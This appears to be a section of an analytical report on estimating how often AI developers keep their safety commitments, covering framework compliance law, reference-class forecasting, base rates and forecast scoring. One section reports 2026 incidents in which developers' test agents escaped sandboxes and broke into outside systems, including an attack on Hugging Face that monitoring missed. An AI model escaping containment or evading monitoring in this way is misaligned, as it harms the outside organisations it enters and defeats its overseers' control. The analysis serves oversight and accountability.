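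Superalignment and the pause pledge are well known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often developers withdraw their aims. Such an estimate would require a full list of aims drawn up in advance. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the start of such a list, but only for one company.

### Whether a developer has broken its own framework

California's SB 53 gives courts a way to decide whether large AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission's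 regulator for AI.

Neither system appears to have produced a public ruling that a developer broke its own framework. The laws are too new for the lack of rulings to be much evidence of how well companies comply.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models against behaviour like deception and the sabotage of safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore the new law, because it didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

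OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber skills could also work autonomously over long periods, and that this model couldn't. If a reader in 2025 could have read the rule either way, a scorer should mark that part of the aim as unverifiable and ask OpenAI to rewrite it. Accepting the company's later explanation would let it choose a meaning after seeing the result.

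A similar dispute followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) quoted critics who thought the models involved already met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level at which its framework requires further safeguards before development can continue. OpenAI didn't classify any model as Critical until September. An if-then rule is much weaker when the company decides whether the condition has been met, because it can avoid breaking the rule by not declaring that a model has reached the threshold.

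The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies put releasing a model ahead of their safety commitments when the two conflict. The group keeps a public record of changes to commitments and violations of them. This record is useful for finding possible breaches, but calculating a success rate would also require a comparable record of the commitments companies kept.

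The most serious case so far is California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI told people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. These allegations concern whether OpenAI did what it said it would, and a court may eventually decide whether they are true.

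IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI could therefore win or lose without the court deciding whether it broke its published framework. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

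The European process is at an earlier stage. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Such requests come before any formal proceedings and don't imply that a company has done anything wrong.

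In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act covers it. Some think the law applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) said the office wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

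Legal penalties may also change what companies promise. If a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". Compliance could then rise even as the frameworks require less, so an assessor should track what companies promise as well as how often they keep their promises.

### Models that reached outside systems

Developers test models for dangerous skills in closed environments, often called sandboxes, meant to keep them away from real targets. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed or confirmed that, during testing, their models had got into outside systems without permission. cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta came to light after the attack on Hugging Face.

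That attack involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has since told the state's lawyers that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Anthropic reviewed its old test records and found intrusions into three organisations.

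If a company aims to let no model under test reach an outside system without permission, one confirmed case means it has failed. By that standard, all four developers failed in 2026. OpenAI's monitoring also failed in the Hugging Face attack, which the company learned about from the victim days later. Other organisations may have noticed nothing, or may not have known whom to tell.

The sandboxes may have stopped thousands of other attempts, so these events don't show that containment is useless. Without the sandboxes, the same tests would presumably have caused far more intrusions. To estimate how many more, a developer would need to count the attempts the sandboxes blocked as well as those that got through.

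The disclosures cannot be turned into a failure rate because nobody has published the necessary numbers. A company with 80 losses of control would have a rate of one in 1,250 if it ran 100,000 tests, but one in 125,000 if it ran ten million. (The numbers of tests are invented.) A rate per test would also leave out how long each test lasted and what the model could do, even though a week-long hacking exercise is far riskier than a short quiz.

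Companies would also have to agree on what to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as about 700 if each agent is counted separately, or as one for each system the agents entered. A count of failed barriers would include every test in which a model could reach the open internet without permission, but a count of harm to outsiders would include only the tests in which the model broke into a system. "Loss of control" is even vaguer, because it could include an agent that ignored an instruction and harmed nobody.

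In a separate lawsuit against five developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that the number of events reportedly under investigation grew from dozens to hundreds and then thousands after July. Some of that growth must come from companies searching records they had never checked, so the increase doesn't show that incidents became more common.

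For the same reason, the four companies that have disclosed incidents aren't necessarily worse than the rest. A developer that has reported nothing may have better sandboxes, may run less demanding tests, or may not have looked for incidents. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they admit would penalise the ones that searched hardest.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state could use those reports to calculate a rate of unauthorised intrusions if it set one definition for all developers and also collected the number and length of the tests each company ran. Developers could start sooner by publishing those figures for 2026, along with the share of planted escapes that their monitoring caught.

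## Applying a rate from another field to an AI developer

AI developers have too short a record to give a reliable success rate. Anyone forecasting whether a new safety programme will achieve its aims will therefore start with a rate from an older field, and has to judge how well it applies to AI developers.

### The case for starting from past cases

People who run a project usually forecast its outcome from their own plan. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls this the inside view. The inside view makes forecasts too optimistic because people treat their project as unique and neglect statistics on past ones. Someone who takes the outside view first asks how similar projects turned out.

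Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members wrote down estimates of how long the work would take, which ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

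Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that such an accurate forecast was surely a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. The forecaster can then adjust for what is unusual about the case. For example, to guess a woman's height, you would start from the average for women in her city and raise your guess if you learned that her son is the starting centre on his school's basketball team.

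Flyvbjerg developed this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a set of similar past projects, works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that spread. In his data on large transport projects, rail lines cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. The forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. In 2004, the British government adopted the method for large transport projects.

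Flyvbjerg blames forecasters' errors on optimism in some cases and deliberate misrepresentation in others, since a project that looks cheap is more likely to win funding. If forecasters had only lacked good data, they would have erred in both directions, and their errors would have shrunk over time. Optimism and misrepresentation could also affect AI developers' forecasts. A research team may sincerely underestimate a hard problem, and a company may announce an ambitious safety goal for the publicity. An outsider usually can't tell which has happened, but a forecast based on past results avoids both problems, provided companies didn't also misreport those results.

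Flyvbjerg accepts that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. The method works best for projects that are new to the organisation but use well-known technology. Isolating a computer network fits that description, but proving that a model has no hidden aims doesn't. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, and an AI catastrophe would be one of those.

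### One goal, several reference classes

Anthropic's goal for automated attack investigations, due on 1 January 2027, can be correctly described in three ways, each suggesting a different probability that it will be met. It is a dated corporate target, and 61% of firms met theirs in the study of climate pledges. It is also a voluntary AI safety commitment, and companies could show public proof for 52.5% of the White House indicators. Finally, it is a goal on Anthropic's roadmap, where 50% or 67% of the six expired goals were finished by their first deadline, depending on whether one of them was a day late. Stricter or more lenient scoring of those six goals gives anything from 33% to 83%.

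Philosophers call this the reference class problem. People who define probability as a frequency face it because they have to say which frequency they mean. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability also face versions of it, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. An assessor therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the estimate a personal judgement, because the judgement still depends on which past cases the assessor had in mind.

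*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. If assessors had scored 2,000 goals from 50 AI developers, they could check whether the type of goal, the company or the time allowed best predicted success, but nobody has such a list yet.

Until then, an assessor can pick several plausible classes before looking up their rates, and report the whole range. Picking the classes first prevents an assessor who dislikes a company from searching for a class with a low rate. With the roadmap scored by its deadlines alone, the range for the attack-investigations goal is 50% to 67%, which is narrow enough that the choice of class hardly matters. The choice would determine the answer for "organisational change", where published success rates run from 12% to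 88%.

### Why a result can fail in a new place

A reference class gives the rate at which something worked but not the reason it worked, and that reason may be missing in the new setting. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) distinguishes between "it works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, and "it will work for us", which a decision maker needs to know.

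Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined food for young children, health care and lessons for mothers. It covered rural areas with about nine million people. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. The Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it, although carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

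The project had done much of what it set out to do, but families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. The lessons were for mothers, but men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law decided who ate what. "Teach the mother" had worked in India because the mother controlled the child's food. The principle that applied in both places was "teach whoever controls the child's food".

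An AI developer could make the same mistake with independent safety review. In the Michigan programme, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. A developer might try to copy this by appointing reviewers who write a report before each release. If the reviewers can't delay the release, they lack the nurses' power to stop unsafe work.

Cartwright lists four conditions for a result to carry over to a new setting. The same causal principle must hold in both places. The supporting factors must be present, as when a lesson on feeding needs food to be available. The concrete measure must amount to the same thing in the new setting, a condition the Bangladesh project did not meet. Finally, every link in the chain from measure to result must hold. She gives the example of British social workers who press fathers to attend parenting classes. In some communities, the father may learn something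 useful but also feel publicly humiliated, which could make him violent towards the child.

Hardie (2012) applies the same reasoning to security cameras. If cameras work by getting offenders arrested, they need police nearby, but if they work by deterring people, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. Similarly, when an AI company monitors its own agents, an alert prevents nothing unless someone on duty has the authority to shut the agent down.

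In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) reduces the test for applying a result in a new place to two questions: can the measure play the same causal role in both places, and does the new place have everything the measure needs to work? In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, Cartwright (2011) considers the usual advice, to look for a study in a setting like one's own, hard to follow because researchers run trials precisely because they don't know all the factors that matter. The settings also don't always need to be alike. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears the airways of very different people because nearly everyone's throat has the same structure.

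Cartwright's objection applies most strongly to estimates of effect. A delivery rate summarises how often companies do what they announce. The reasons they do or don't (money, deadlines, embarrassment, competing work) are more alike across industries than the ways needles and jailbreaks cause harm. But delivery rates still depend on those reasons, and an assessor can check them.

### Six conditions for transfer

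A rate from another field is a good starting point for an AI developer to the extent that six conditions hold.

The two fields' aims should be of the same kind, because publishing a report and halving injuries differ in difficulty in any field. The scoring rule should also be the same. Otherwise, the assessor could be comparing a rate that counts withdrawn aims as failures with one that ignores them. Enforcement and commercial pressure should be similar, since a company that risks a fine behaves differently from one that risks losing its lead to a rival.

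The other three conditions concern the hazard. It should stay the same over time. A saw blade will be as dangerous next year as it is now, but attackers study each new filter and developers release a new model every few months. Feedback should be frequent, so that staff learn quickly whether a measure works. Someone should also already know how to achieve the aim. A firm that promises to cut its emissions can buy renewable electricity, but there is not yet a known method that reliably aligns a model more capable than its makers.

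The table shows how well four comparators meet these conditions when the new case is a set of dated public goals from a leading AI developer. The ratings are judgements, and another assessor might change several of them.

| Condition | Climate pledges | Workplace safety programmes | Hospital programmes | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of aim | Partly: public and dated, but always a number | No: fewer injuries | No: better care and fewer infections | Partly: a promise to follow codes |
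| Same scoring rule | Nearly: met, missed or disappeared | No: change in injuries | No: change against other hospitals | No: emissions against similar plants |
| Similar enforcement and commercial pressure | Partly: few penalties, but no race to release a product | No: legal duties and inspectors | No: little competition, much public money | Mostly: voluntary, with no audits in the years studied |
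| Hazard holds still | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Frequent feedback | Yes, every year | Yes | Yes | Yes for emissions, no for explosions |
| Known technical means | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Climate pledges are the best available source for a delivery rate. They are also the only comparator here for which researchers counted targets that disappeared, which matters because AI developers withdraw aims too. The rate could be too high for AI developers, because many of them face harder technical problems and stronger competition. It could also be too low, because the climate targets required large cuts over several years, while one of Anthropic's first goals required only a report within weeks.

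None of the four provides an effect rate that an assessor could apply to catastrophic misuse. In all of them, the hazards were fairly stable and the harm could be counted. The closest match is between workplace engineering changes and controls on a developer's own staff and systems. Removing an employee's ability to copy model weights is like removing the old needles from a ward, because both work without anyone needing to remember a rule.

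Responsible Care's incentives are the most similar to an AI developer's, but the studies compare members with non-members and don't report what share of members succeeded. They therefore give a reason for caution about voluntary codes without audits, but not a starting rate. Responsible Care is also becoming less relevant where the law now requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

One failed condition can matter more than five that hold. If nobody knows how to achieve an aim, a 61% success rate isn't believable, even with frequent feedback and an identical scoring rule.

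### Whether AI companies can become highly reliable in time

Some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the standard examples are nuclear power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. If AI developers could work the same way, the starting estimate of their safety programmes' success rate should be much higher than for most corporate programmes.

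*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that such organisations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable technical components because people actively manage the weaknesses. The organisations spread responsibility for safety widely, make clear who is accountable for each decision, and use the experience of the people who do the work. This is encouraging for AI, whose components are certainly unreliable.

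But the same paper warns that a safety culture "is not an operating system", meaning that a company can't install one as a fix. Culture affects which precautions staff regard as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't carry them out. A developer could hold weekly safety meetings like those on an aircraft carrier and still have engineers who think delaying a launch would end their careers.

The argument that AI companies may run out of time is based on how long one hospital system took to become safer. Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa, tried to copy high-reliability organisations and reported a large fall in its rate of serious safety events. The changes to management and culture took about eight years, in a profession where everyone already wanted to avoid killing patients. A developer that began in 2026 and took as long would finish in about 2034. Shane Legg, a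 co-founder of DeepMind, once gave a 50% chance that AI with general human abilities would exist by 2030.

The eight years are weak evidence because they come from one hospital group's own before-and-after figures, with no comparison group and no clear definition of a serious safety event. British hospitals improved whether or not they joined a special programme, so we can't tell how much of the change in Iowa came from the new culture. One case also can't establish a minimum. A company with a few thousand staff and no old habits might change faster or never change at all.

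Particular practices can spread faster than a culture. Michigan's intensive care units, for example, reported far fewer infections within 18 months. An AI developer can also build many precautions into software, such as a block that keeps an agent off the internet whatever its operators believe about safety. Culture matters more when somebody wants to switch a precaution off. A promise to halt work at a dangerous capability depends on culture most, because staff have to notice the threshold, managers have to accept the delay, and researchers have to stay with the company when their work stops.

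There are also reasons to expect AI companies to find this harder than hospitals did:

- Staff disagree about what the main risks are, and a shared culture usually starts from agreement about the danger.
- A nurse may see a patient die, while the worst harms from AI are rare and would mostly fall on people outside the company.
- Checklists and drills build habits around hazards that people already meet every day, and many of the risks from AI don't lend themselves to a routine.
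- Many researchers come from universities, where few people think of their work as dangerous, or from start-ups that prize speed.

The second reason has weakened since July 2026. Developers have now seen their own agents break into other organisations' systems, and they can investigate those events the way airlines investigate near misses. Outsiders can check whether they do.

Nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers may also be the wrong model, because they repeat well-understood operations, while an AI developer builds something new each time. Chip designers and makers of self-driving cars are closer, since they too create new systems in which an undetected fault can cost billions. They often employ a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find as many serious faults as possible before release. An AI developer could copy that structure in months, but it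 would still need managers who delay the release when the team finds a serious fault.

Another argument is that companies rarely develop such habits unless a regulator forces them to. Most high-reliability organisations answer to strict regulators, and so do banks and drug companies with good risk management. If this is right, an assessor should look at a developer's legal duties before its stated values. The argument is hard to test because governments regulate the most dangerous industries most heavily, so few organisations have had strong reasons to be careful but no regulator.

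Auditors could help to establish how mature a particular company's safety culture is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes stages of safety culture from "pathological", where people blame others and deny problems, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive, to high-reliability. It recommends that auditors of AI developers check whether staff actively look for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether the company has written policies. An auditor might ask for the last ten faults that employees reported and what the company changed after each.

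The main problem for a forecast is that researchers studied organisations that already had excellent records, so their findings don't show what share of organisations that try to become highly reliable succeed. Using the accident rate of aircraft carriers for an AI developer would be like estimating a start-up's prospects from the five largest companies in the world. The right reference class is every organisation that has tried to become highly reliable, but nobody appears to have listed them.

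### Adjusting for a different mix of aims

Even when the conditions for transfer mostly hold, the AI developer's aims may be harder or easier overall than those of the companies the rate came from, but an assessor can correct for this.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when researchers may apply the result of an experiment to a different population. It gives the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect from Los Angeles would be wrong there. If each age group responds in the same way in both cities, researchers can estimate the average effect in New York by weighting each group's result by its share of New York's population.

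The same calculation works for success rates, with types of aim in place of age groups:

new rate = sum over types of aim of (success rate for that type × its share in the new setting)

Take an industry in which companies delivered 85% of their paperwork aims, such as publishing a policy, 60% of their aims for measurable performance, and 25% of their aims to solve an open research problem. An AI developer whose goals are 60% paperwork, 30% performance and 10% research would have an expected rate of

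0.85 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.715, or 71.5%

A more ambitious developer, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, would have

0.85 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.535, or 53.5%

All these figures are invented. The two developers are equally good at every type of work, yet their expected rates differ by 18 percentage points. In a league table of delivery rates, the developer that attempts less research would rank higher.

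Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century, and the arithmetic is simple. It is harder to justify the assumption that the rate for each type of aim carries over, so that a performance aim, for example, is as likely to succeed at an AI developer as at the older companies. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer listing the threats to a generalisation to stating the assumptions behind it, because a stated assumption invites criticism. An assessor should state the assumption anyway, so that critics can say which of the three rates they think is wrong and by how much.

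The assumption can fail because the type is only a rough sign of what affects the outcome. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers record people's language skills instead of their ages, but age, not skill, affects how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers reach a given level of skill at a younger age, people with the same score will respond differently in the two cities, and reweighting by skill will give the wrong answer.

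The "paperwork" category could mislead an assessor in the same way. Suppose companies deliver 90% of easy reports and 40% of hard ones. In the old industry nine reports in ten were easy, which gives the 85% above. At the AI developer half are hard, because a report on whether a model is safe may require new research. The paperwork rate there is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%, and the ambitious developer's expected rate falls from 53.5% to 47.5%. An assessor can avoid this error by sorting aims by difficulty rather than by what the company will deliver.

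The calculation can also fail if the programme changes the mix. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula is wrong when the treatment affects the variable that defines the groups. Public scoring could have this effect on safety goals, because the ambitious developer might drop most of its research goals and publish the easier mix if it learns that outsiders will grade it. Its expected rate would rise from 53.5% to 71.5% even though its staff had become no better at meeting any type of goal. An assessor should use the shares the company actually publishes and report any change in them alongside the success rate.

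Nobody has yet published reliable delivery rates by type for AI developers. The White House scores hint at how large the differences might be, although they count only public evidence. Every company published what its models can do, but companies earned about 17% of the points for protecting model weights.

### A worked estimate

In the example of the attack-investigations goal, success means completing every part by 1 January 2027. The assessor needs a starting estimate, a way to update it using Anthropic's record, and a measure of the result's uncertainty.

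A Beta distribution does all of this by describing uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, which behave like counts of past successes and failures. Beta(6,4) has a mean of 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.60, close to the climate-pledge rate, and has the same weight as evidence from ten goals, six of which companies had met. The assessor updates it by adding 1 to the first number for each new success and 1 to the second for each new failure.

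The weight of ten goals is a judgement about how similar climate pledges are to AI safety goals. If the assessor entered the climate study at full weight, as 633 successes and 408 failures, the estimate would be 0.61 whether Anthropic had met two of its six roadmap goals or five. With a weight of only two goals, the estimate would be 0.40 if Anthropic had met two and 0.78 if it had met five. A weight of ten lets the company's own record affect the estimate without dominating it.

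Six roadmap goals have expired, and the number that Anthropic met depends on the scorer:

| Goals met | Scorer's approach | Updated distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None scored yet | Starting estimate only | Beta(6,4) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| 2 of 6 | Strict on both the project launch and the policy roadmap | Beta(8,8) | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 3 of 6 | Strict on the project launch only | Beta(9,7) | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.79 |
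| 4 of 6 | Lenient on both | Beta(10,6) | 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| 5 of 6 | Accepts the company's account | Beta(11,5) | 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.88 |

The intervals are so wide that, even under the most generous scoring, the true rate could be below one-half. They also don't account for the possibility that climate pledges are the wrong reference class.

They may still be too narrow, because six goals from one company are not six independent cases. The same managers set the priorities for all of them, and one decision to move staff can delay several at once. Three of the six also belonged to a single line of security work. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the formula

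effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between cases from the same source. With n = 6 and an invented correlation of 0.3, the six goals count for 6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4 independent ones. The mean then runs from 0.55 with two successes to 0.65 with five, so the disagreement between scorers matters less. With four successes it is 0.61, and the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.85.

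The assessor should clearly apply this discount when forecasting a different developer's results. For Anthropic's own next goal, some of the causes its goals share help predict the result, because managers who are careful in April will probably still be careful in December. The assessor should still discount temporary causes, such as an emergency that occupied the security team for one summer. A forecast of about 60% is reasonable under either approach.

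The assessor can now adjust the estimate for the particular goal. Anthropic has logged no change to this one, and it finished one of the two other goals with the same deadline early. Those facts might justify moving the estimate a few points in either direction. An assessor who moves it from 60% to 90% should be able to name evidence that most companies that missed their targets lacked at the same stage.

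So far the estimate covers only delivery. To find the chance that a programme is both delivered and effective, the assessor multiplies by the chance that a delivered programme reduces harm. The evidence from other fields supports only a broad range for this. None of the five teaching programmes in the Campbell review reduced injuries significantly, about half of the safety education studies and government nudges had a significant benefit, and so did ten of 13 engineering changes. For a programme that mixes several kinds of measure, 20% to 60% seems fair, which gives

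0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The chance that such a programme arrives on time and reduces harm is therefore roughly 12% to 36%. For a programme of automatic technical controls, a range of 50% to 80% would be easier to defend, and the result would be 30% to 48%.

These products need careful reading. They give the chance of some reduction in harm, which might be tiny. The shares behind them count statistically significant results, so they depend on how large the studies were. And a programme that arrives late or incomplete can still help. If a delivered programme has a 40% chance of reducing harm and an undelivered one has a 10% chance, the total is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 28%, compared with 24% for delivered programmes alone. (The 40% and 10% are invented.)

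None of this applies to the risk of catastrophe. The multiplier comes from injuries and infections that researchers could count, and the comparison fields provide no evidence of how often a programme prevents an event that has never happened.

### Recording the forecast and scoring it

A forecast is useful later only if nobody can reinterpret it. Along with the saved goal and its scoring rule, the assessor should record the probability, the date of the forecast and the name of whoever will decide the result. Recording the base rate separately from the final probability also helps. After enough forecasts, the assessor can compare the accuracy of the two to see whether adjusting for the details of each case made the forecasts better or worse.

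For the attack-investigations goal, an entry made in late November 2026 might read: "60% that Anthropic completes every part by 1 January 2027, according to its own published account; base rate 60%, no adjustment." If a second scorer would also require outside evidence, that forecast needs a separate probability, which should be lower.

Forecasters commonly grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

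Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If Anthropic meets the goal, the 60% forecast scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, and if it misses, the forecast scores 0.60² = 0.36. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Confident mistakes get the worst scores. For example, a 95% forecast scores 0.90 if the goal is missed.

One score is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the assessor should average many. Suppose someone uses the rates by type above to forecast four goals at 85%, 85%, 60% and 25%, and only the 25% goal, the research one, fails. The forecaster's average is 0.07, much better than the 0.21 of a rival who said 60% for all four. If one of the 85% goals had also failed, the averages would have been 0.24 and 0.26, and most of that advantage would have disappeared. Scores from goals that share a deadline at one company are even weaker evidence, because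 one emergency could make all the goals fail.

Forecasts about effect are harder to score because the outcome is itself an estimate. An assessor who gives a new filter a 40% chance of reducing misuse has to specify in advance which comparison will be used to score the forecast, for example a randomised test with 40 hired attackers, and how large a reduction will count as success. If the company never runs the comparison, the assessor should list the forecast as unscored alongside those that were right or wrong.
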